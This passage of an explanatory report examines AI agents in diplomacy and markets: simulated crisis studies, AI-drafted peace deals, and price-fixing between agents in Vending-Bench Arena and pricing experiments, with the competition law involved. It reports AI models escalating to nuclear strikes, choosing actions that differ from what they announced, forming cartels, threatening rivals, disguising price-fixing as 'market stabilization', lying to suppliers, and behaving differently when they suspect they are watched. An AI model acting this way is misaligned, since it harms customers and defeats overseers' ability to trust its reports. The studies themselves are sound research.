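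A slower change is less dangerous. If A's chance of winning rose by four percentage points a year for ten years, A could remove B's reason to attack by giving B a large enough share of the income each year. In the first year, A would have to give up 9.6 of the 10.

An AI negotiator could work out such a schedule and suggest arms limits that slow the shift, but it couldn't make A's next government follow the schedule. Published code can control money that a third party holds, so A could leave a deposit abroad that it would lose if it broke the lasting split. But A would gain 50 next year by breaking it, so the deposit would have to be worth half as much as the territory. Rapid progress in AI could create the same problem if one government expects a rival to gain a decisive lead and can't trust it not to use that lead later.

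### Winning approval at home

Governments do keep many promises that no one can enforce. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, West Germany promised extra economic stimulus, Japan promised to seek faster growth, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before President Carter acted on oil. Putnam (1988) points out in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* that Carter should have been strongly tempted to back out, but doing so would have caused serious political and diplomatic damage.

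Putnam describes negotiations like these as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with domestic groups at another, and both tables must accept the same agreement. He calls the range of agreements that a country's domestic groups would approve its "win-set". Approval need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

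Suppose two countries are dividing 100 in gains from a trade deal, and each legislature will approve any share of at least 40. The first country can get anything from 40 to 60. If the second country then requires a two-thirds majority, which raises its minimum share to 55, the first can get at most 45. The stricter requirement helps the second country's negotiator, much as a strict mandate can help a firm's agent. During talks over the Panama Canal, US negotiators warned several times that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But if the first country's legislature also insists on 55, no deal is possible. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that failed for domestic reasons in one country or the other.

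A leader can also make a promise in good faith and be unable to keep it. After trade negotiations in the 1960s, Congress refused to abolish a customs rule that American negotiators had agreed to drop. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", as opposed to deliberate cheating. The two can be hard to distinguish, and a government that has changed its mind has an incentive to blame its parliament.

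AI could help negotiators by predicting which terms would get enough votes for ratification, finding compensation for groups that would lose, and checking wording for problems in advance. That might prevent some involuntary defections. But legislators could still reject terms that were predicted to pass, and ratification may take a year even if an agent drafts the treaty in an afternoon. Commitment through readable programs also works poorly when the final decision belongs to a legislature, which runs no such program.

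It can also be unclear what the agent's instructions should be. At Bonn, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt publicly resisted the stimulus that other governments demanded, but privately he favoured it. Without foreign pressure, he would have struggled to get it past the finance ministry, the banks and his coalition partners. An AI negotiator working from Germany's official position would have treated the stimulus as a concession and tried to avoid it, even though the chancellor wanted it.

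### Choosing between goals with little room for error

A firm can usually put a monetary value on delivery dates and payment terms. A government may want security, economic advantage, international legitimacy and re-election, and its members often disagree about which matters most. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that defining success in foreign policy is therefore partly a political act. An AI negotiator can show how the best package of terms changes as a government gives more weight to security or to trade, but it can't determine which weights are correct. If officials let it choose the weights, they are letting it make a political decision.

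Mistakes are also harder to learn from. Walmart could test its chatbot on 89 suppliers before using it more widely, but a government can't run a trial version of a ceasefire. It may take years to discover whether a concession was wise, and no one can observe what would have happened without it. Pozniak and Sania add that several ministries or allied countries may use the same model, so one flaw could affect them all at once.

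An AI system can lower some of these risks by checking a draft for contradictions or listing ways it might fail. Governments can lower them further by requiring a person to approve anything binding. Neither measure makes a bad decision reversible once a government has acted on it.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have more often tested whether language models start or escalate conflicts than whether they can settle them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, used simulations in which eight copies of one model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Average escalation was higher at the end than at the start for all five models in all three scenarios, though most of these increases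 weren't statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions.

Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and the models they tested are long out of date. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar results in 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini.

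More recent models can still be very aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could be different. Actions matched announcements about 70% of the time. The options included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them, even when losing.

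GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Because the models chose moves from an escalation ladder instead of drafting terms, and every game ended with a winner, the games show little about whether the models could have divided the disputed territory. Still, a negotiator that never concedes when losing would be a poor choice for ending a war.

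*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested a much simpler situation that resembles Fearon's problem of surprise attack. In each period, two agents each choose to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks, so a victim can't retaliate. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is the second-best result, mutual attack is third, and being attacked while doing nothing is the worst. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model) played 320 games under four sets of rules.

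| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know the game lasts ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents that can exchange non-binding messages | 42.5% |

The first three results fit the theory. A third agent adds another possible attacker, and a known end undermines cooperation, as it does in the monthly supply deal. The drop with messages is harder to interpret, because nearly all the wars began in the first period, before agents could read each other's messages. The prospect of talking seems to have made them more peaceful. The models also differed greatly. GPT-5 ended up at war in 96% of its games, while Sonnet never did in either the basic game or the one with messages.

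*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students at US universities in exercises on the Middle East, US–China tensions over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The students and models chose economic, security and political actions from the same menus. In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students 25–54% of the time. Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the students most closely. In the second round, the range fell to 16–33%.

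Each menu had three to six options, so choosing at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. The models' second-round choices matched hardly more often than that. This may be due more to the test than to the models. The students saw and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, but the published prompt asked a model to make both rounds' decisions for every country in one answer. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, also had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figures. Even close agreement with the students wouldn't show that the models decided well.

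The models' explanations mostly emphasised stability, economic interests and avoiding escalation, even as the actions they chose became more severe in the second round. A government that reads only an agent's stated reasons could therefore misjudge what the agent is about to do.

The simulations all show that changes to the rules, such as a deadline, a third player or a message channel, can greatly alter how a model behaves. A model that stays calm in one crisis exercise may not stay calm in another. Neither these studies nor TradeWar, which enforces deals automatically, tests whether AI agents can write a treaty that states would keep.

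### How governments and mediators use AI

*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025) reports that diplomats already use AI for many routine tasks, such as drafting speeches and bilateral agreements, translating, studying their counterparts and testing arguments before talks. The UK's Foreign Office uses a language model to draft replies to routine consular emails, which officials approve or edit. Slunkin, a former diplomat, expects negotiation to be the hardest part of the job to replace, partly because negotiators also have to bargain with their own side.

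AI may help small delegations most. Climate talks can involve more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of documents. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn to prepare with an AI tool that interviewed them, organised their priorities and looked for common ground. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, 91% of participants said they found insights they would otherwise have missed, and coordination time fell by 60%. Leaders of ComplexChaos, the start-up that supplied the tool, wrote the article, and the figures come from participants' feedback. The project involved preparation among countries with much in common, so it doesn't show whether the tool helped them get better terms from anyone else.

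AI can also draft possible settlements. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, tested this in *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*. It gave language models the text of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 articles about ending the war in Ukraine, then asked for a minimal, a moderate and an ambitious agreement. The models identified the main issues, including territory, security guarantees and monitoring. But the ambitious draft included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, which Ukraine and its allies would be very unlikely to want.

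The researchers then requested a version more favourable to Ukraine. The new draft removed the pact but had Ukraine promise to stay non-aligned while keeping the right to join NATO, two terms that are hard to reconcile. Producing several drafts quickly can help people think through the alternatives, but it doesn't make any of them acceptable to both sides. CSIS concludes that AI can't replace the political decisions that end a war.

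Advice can also be bad in ways that someone in a crisis may not notice. On June 26, 2025, IFIT, an organisation that works on conflict resolution, asked six models for advice about situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five researchers scored the answers on ten criteria, such as whether the model looked into the situation before advising and warned about the risks. The average score was 27 out of 100, and the best model, Gemini, scored 37.8. The test used only three situations, and the models are no longer current. IFIT thinks developers could fix some of the problems by changing the models' standing instructions. Models may not need to be more capable to ask questions before recommending anything, as a human mediator normally would.

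In all these cases, people made the decisions, and none involved a state letting an AI conclude an agreement on its behalf. Governments disclose little about how they use AI in sensitive talks, so unpublished cases could exist.

### Testing smaller parts of the work

There is little public research on how well AI handles foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of AI research from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 papers that evaluated AI on statecraft. Five, including Rivera and colleagues' study, dealt with real-world foreign policy, and seven used stand-ins such as Diplomacy or Civilization-style games.

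The true number is probably somewhat higher. Payne's study appeared within the period but isn't among the five. Relevant work can also be hard to identify from titles and abstracts, and governments may have run classified tests. Even several times as many papers would be a small literature for systems that foreign ministries already use.

Pozniak and Sania don't want a general ranking of which model is best at diplomacy. They propose testing narrower tasks, with a person responsible for combining the results:

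| Task | What a test could check |
|---|---|
| Map each party's interests and limits | Missing parties, reliable sources, clear marking of uncertainty |
| Detect signs of escalation | False alarms, resistance to manipulation, realistic confidence |
| Suggest policy options | Legality, trade-offs, alternatives that avoid escalation |
| Review draft wording | Ambiguities, accurate citations, obligations each side takes on |
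| Track compliance | Consistency over time, handling of conflicting sources |

They would also compare people alone, models alone and the two together, because a tool that performs well alone may still make officials careless.

These tests suit the work AI seems most able to contribute, such as reviewing wording. A good review should have caught the contradiction in the Ukraine draft, and experts could check whether it did without agreeing on what a just peace would be. The tests are much less useful for judging an AI negotiator with authority to make concessions. To assess one, researchers would need exercises in which power shifts after signing, legislatures can reject the text and either side can break the deal. They would also have to follow the agreement long enough to see whether it survives.

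## Agreements between AI agents that harm outsiders

A deal between a buyer and a seller usually benefits both without harming anyone else, but when two sellers agree on what to charge, their customers pay more. Collusion is cooperation between agents at the expense of people outside the agreement, and competitors who collude on prices form a cartel. Like any lasting agreement, a cartel needs terms that every member will accept, a way to detect cheating and a reason not to cheat. An AI agent that gets better at making stable deals with suppliers is therefore also better equipped to fix prices with rivals.

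### Why a cartel has to punish undercutting

Suppose two vending machines stand side by side and sell water that costs their operators $1.50 a bottle. Every day, 100 people each buy a bottle from the cheaper machine, or split evenly between the two if the prices match. Competition would push the price down to about $1.51, where each machine earns 50 cents a day. If both charge $2.15 instead, each earns $32.50 a day, and customers pay a total of $64 more per day.

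Either operator can earn even more by cheating. If one charges $2.14 while the other stays at $2.15, the cheaper machine sells all 100 bottles and earns $64 a day, which is $31.50 more than it earns at the agreed price.

If the other machine matches the cut, each earns $32 a day. The cheater then earns 50 cents a day less than under the agreement, so it takes 63 days to lose the $31.50 it gained on the first day. But if the other machine drops its price to $1.51 for a single day before both return to $2.15, the cheater loses at least $32, which is more than it gained. That day also leaves the other machine $31.50 worse off than if it had matched the cut. The threat therefore works only if the cheater expects its rival to take that loss, and if both give enough weight to future profits, as in the monthly supply deal.

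Customers could end up paying $2.15 for different reasons. In an explicit agreement, the operators' agents exchange messages and settle on the price. In tacit coordination, they never communicate, but each keeps its price high because it predicts that a cut would start a price war. The price could also be a mistake. Each agent might routinely add 65 cents to its cost, with no plan to respond if the other charged less.

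The remedy depends on the cause. Blocking messages between the agents would stop only explicit agreements. A price set too high by mistake would last only until one operator tried a lower price and found it more profitable.

### Price floors in the Vending-Bench Arena

The company Andon Labs tests how AI agents run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a single agent $500 and a vending machine, and scores the agent on its bank balance after a simulated year. In a separate version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each gets its own score.

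Claude models have repeatedly fixed prices in Vending-Bench Arena. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes one case in which Claude Opus 4.8 accepted a price-fixing proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Cartels need a way to punish members who undercut the agreed price, and Opus 4.8 threatened a competitor with a price war for doing so.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes five games played in June between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel but still finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none. In one game, Fable 5 first rejected price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

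The July round included a cartel that collapsed almost immediately. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that no one sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Syzov (2026), who retells the same account, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, and Sol asked the simulation's management to penalise Opus 5 for breaking the agreement, but management never intervened in any dispute.

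Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models in the September round did not collude. The September balances below are averages over four games, and the July balances are approximate figures from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

| Arena round | Model | Part in price-fixing | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a floor, then undercut it | $7,400 |
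| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Agreed to the floor, then matched the cut | $7,000 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Agreed to the floor | $3,200 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | None | $10,530 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Considered it about 30 times, never took part | $8,094 |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | None | $7,930 |

Some press reports give a much higher figure for Opus 5, $11,182, which is its average from the single-agent test, where it had no rivals to collude with. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won the competition with that amount, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also presents it as a competitive result. This error makes collusion look more profitable than it was.

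The Arena gives little evidence that collusion increases earnings. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, yet it finished the July round behind the model that had cheated it. The September models earned more without forming cartels, but they were also newer and may have been better at the business.

These results come from a handful of games in which agents were told to make as much money as possible. *Andon Labs*, a reference page about the company, reports that the prompt in an earlier Arena round threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation and used this to justify colluding. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it suspected that the simulation would punish it. A model that refuses out of fear of punishment may collude when it expects no one to notice.

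All three September models lied to suppliers, for example by inventing lower quotes from competitors, so refusing to join a cartel isn't evidence of general honesty.

### Checking whether anyone enforces the price

The agents in the Arena left emails that show what they agreed. Collusion is much harder to identify when agents only post prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer first released in 2024, made this a prominent question. Their GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price in a simulated market without being told to collude. To test whether fear of retaliation kept prices up, Fish and colleagues checked whether each agent's price followed its rival's earlier price. They also read the agents' written plans and tested how the agents behaved when given different plans.

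In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) use a more direct test. They copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare its rival's next prices in the two versions. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the researchers force one down to 1.63. A rival that matches the cut will then charge 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original. The two versions use the same random numbers, so the forced cut should account for most of the difference.

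In this market, even a seller that cared only about today's profit would respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price by 29% to 44% as much, so a small response isn't evidence of punishment. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response and check whether the cut would have been profitable. They also multiply all prices and costs by ten. This shouldn't affect a strategic seller, but it reveals one that follows a fixed rule, such as always adding half a unit to its cost.

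They used this test on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, after training it to maximise profit against different rivals. Each trained model then faced a copy of itself:

| Training | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% price cut | Whether undercutting paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | None | Yes |
| Against its own copy | About the same | None | No clear effect |
| Against a rival that copied its last price | 150% | None | Yes |
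| Against a rival that often cheated | 149% | Matched it fully | No |

The untrained model charged so much that it lost most of its customers. This was a mistake that hurt its own profits, though anyone who looked only at its prices might have suspected a cartel.

The last two rows matter more for regulators, who could not have told the two pairs of sellers apart by their normal prices or profits. Both pairs charged about twice their cost and made almost the same profit. In one pair, the sellers had only learned not to cut prices, and neither would have responded if the other had cut its price. In the other pair, each seller would have matched a cut and made it unprofitable.

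This enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other seller matched them. The models never learned on their own to start the price war that would have stopped a rival from cheating, because they almost never tried one during training. When Tran and Yu forced price wars in certain training situations, the models learned to use them, but mostly in those same situations.

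Tran and Yu also tested nine pricing agents that received instructions but no extra training. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, by matching them in full. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never carried them out, so an agent's written reasoning is poor evidence of what it will do.

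Tran and Yu's results also weaken part of the earlier evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced the same pattern of prices following a rival's earlier prices even when instructed to consider only the current period, which should rule out strategic punishment. The pattern alone therefore can't show that anyone is enforcing high prices. This doesn't overturn Fish and colleagues' main finding, since Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4 and ran shorter games.

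The pricing agents in these tests could not negotiate with each other, so the tests did not measure the use of threats to enforce a cartel. Arena agents can threaten a competitor by email, which gives them a way to enforce one.

### More sellers and different agents

Cartels become harder to sustain as more sellers join. If five vending machines shared the 100 customers, each would earn $13 a day at $2.15. A machine that cut its price to $2.14 would earn an extra $51 on the first day. It would take a four-day price war to cancel out that gain, compared with one day when there were only two machines.

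*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Two agents instructed to maximise long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more, and five charged 3% more. The exception was a group of three, which charged 36% more. The competitive price normally falls as sellers join, which may explain part of the increase from two agents to three.

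Differences between the agents also reduced prices. Prices fell from 22% above the competitive level to 10% above it when one agent considered only short-term profit, and to 7% above it when one agent had less data on its rival's past prices. When an LLM faced a simpler pricing program that learned by trial and error, prices stayed 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

But prices can stay high even when the models in a market differ greatly in ability. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion still charged 21% more than the competitive price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

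Keppo and colleagues define collusion by stable, high prices, because those harm customers, and they don't try to identify the mechanism behind them. Tran and Yu would call such prices collusion only if the agents punished undercutting. The first definition is better for measuring harm, but a regulator also needs to know the cause before choosing a remedy. Breaking up shared data might weaken a cartel, but it would not help if prices were high because two agents both misjudged their customers.

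Keppo and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations only when all the local competitors used it. This evidence from real markets fits the idea that prices rise when similar systems face each other, but it concerns older software, not LLMs.

### What competition law prohibits

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal regardless of its effects. Using software to carry out such an agreement is no defence. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters online, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code that applied the agreed prices. Tacit coordination, in which companies keep prices high by watching and responding to each other's prices without an agreement, is largely legal, although it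 can cost customers as much as price-fixing.

Liability is less clear when two AI agents agree on a price without anyone asking them to. A company can't easily escape liability by showing that it told its agent not to collude. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld a company's antitrust conviction even though the employee responsible had acted against its instructions. US law also allows software to form contracts that no person has reviewed, which supports treating an agreement between agents as an agreement between their principals. However, contract law doesn't settle how antitrust law applies. Criminal charges generally require proof of intent, so a firm whose agent fixed prices unasked would probably face a greater risk of civil claims than of prosecution.

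The Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as an unfair method of competition, even though a rejected invitation isn't an agreement under the Sherman Act. A company whose agent sent emails like Fable 5's could therefore face an investigation even if no rival accepted.

Firms that use the same pricing software present a different problem. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an appeals court ruled that hotels had not restrained trade merely by separately licensing the same software. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, focused on the sharing of landlords' private data. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage could train its models only on private data at least 12 months old, and could not use competitors' private data to set current rents.

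Some states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends. The law also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Its definition could cover an LLM that two shops use to track each other's prices, but the shops would break the law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion. A New York law in force since December 2025 is narrower but stricter. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords to recommend prices.

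European Union law covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which competitors knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Companies may adapt independently to what their rivals do, so purely tacit coordination is usually legal there too. But the European Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the company that uses it, so the company is responsible for what the algorithm does.

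A 2016 decision by the EU's highest court, *VM Remonts*, could also matter for AI agents that an outside company runs. The court held that a company can be liable for an independent contractor's collusion if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk. After the Arena results, a company that gives an agent access to competitors and tells it only to maximise profit would find it harder to argue that collusion was unforeseeable.

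Explicit cartels between AI agents may be easier to prove than human ones, because the agents' emails can be kept. Tacit coordination leaves no such record, and the law would mostly permit it anyway.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

Lawmakers could address tacit coordination by regulating the pricing system itself. The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms, since authorities can test an algorithm, unlike a manager's thoughts. A certification scheme would go further by requiring agents to pass such a test before companies could use them to set prices. An examiner could force one agent to undercut another, as Tran and Yu did, and refuse a certificate if the rival's response would sustain a cartel.

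Basic tests wouldn't be expensive. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models for their whole study, although they also used their own hardware. Realistic tests would cost more. Andon Labs puts the fees for one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 100 runs would cost roughly $10,000 to $81,000. A large retailer could easily afford this, but a small shop might not be able to, especially if it had to repeat the tests after every update.

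The larger problem is that a certificate might be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in use. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompts of 19 trained models, 12 kept to that price instead of following what they had learned. A company could change its prompt the day after certification. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise the test. Research presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, found that the effect of supervising pricing agents varies by model, so examiners couldn't assume that one safeguard would work for every model.

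A test could also penalise ordinary competition, such as matching a rival's lower price. Price matching helps customers when it spreads a discount, but sellers who expect to be matched can be discouraged from offering the discount at all, so the examiner would have to judge the market as well as the agent.

Certification might even make collusion easier. If only a few models were certified, more competitors would use the same one, and Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between agents keep prices down. A narrower requirement may be better. Regulators could test agents only in markets with two to four large sellers, where the simulated price increases were greatest, and require companies to keep records of their agents' instructions and messages. Small firms in crowded markets would avoid most of the cost.

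Developers and users can also make collusion less likely without a certificate. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, its prices changed in response. The refusals by Opus 5.5, whose predecessor had joined cartels in every Arena game, suggest that a new version of a model can stop colluding. But a company that profits from high prices has less reason than its customers to insist on such a change.

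### Tools that also help cartels

Many of the methods that help honest parties keep agreements would also help a cartel. Private messages let a buyer and a supplier find better terms, but they also let two suppliers agree on a minimum price. A company can often separate these uses by looking at who is talking. It could let its agent negotiate freely with suppliers and customers but block or closely monitor messages to competitors. Some companies trade with their competitors, as when an online retailer sells its own products alongside those of its suppliers, and their agents would need limits on topics as well as contacts.

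Transparency is harder to restrict because customers need to see prices to compare them, and a cartel uses the same prices to detect cheating. Regulators can limit the exchange of private data, as in the RealPage settlement, without hiding public prices. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, giving one agent less information about its rival's past prices greatly reduced the price increase. However, competitors can record prices as soon as they become public, so a rule that hides old prices would have little effect on a well-organised company.

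A model shared by rival companies can be useful as a neutral go-between but risky as a pricing agent. The companies could use one model to settle a contract dispute and still set their prices separately. If that model also receives each company's planned prices, it should not advise any of them on pricing.

Harmful and legitimate uses are hardest to separate for commitment tools, because programs that can read each other can enforce a price floor as reliably as a supply contract. Sealed hardware that keeps an invention private during a sale would also hide an attempt to fix prices. The hardware could keep an encrypted record that only a court could open, but honest users would then have to accept some risk to their secrets, and competitors who wanted to fix prices would look for hardware that keeps no record.
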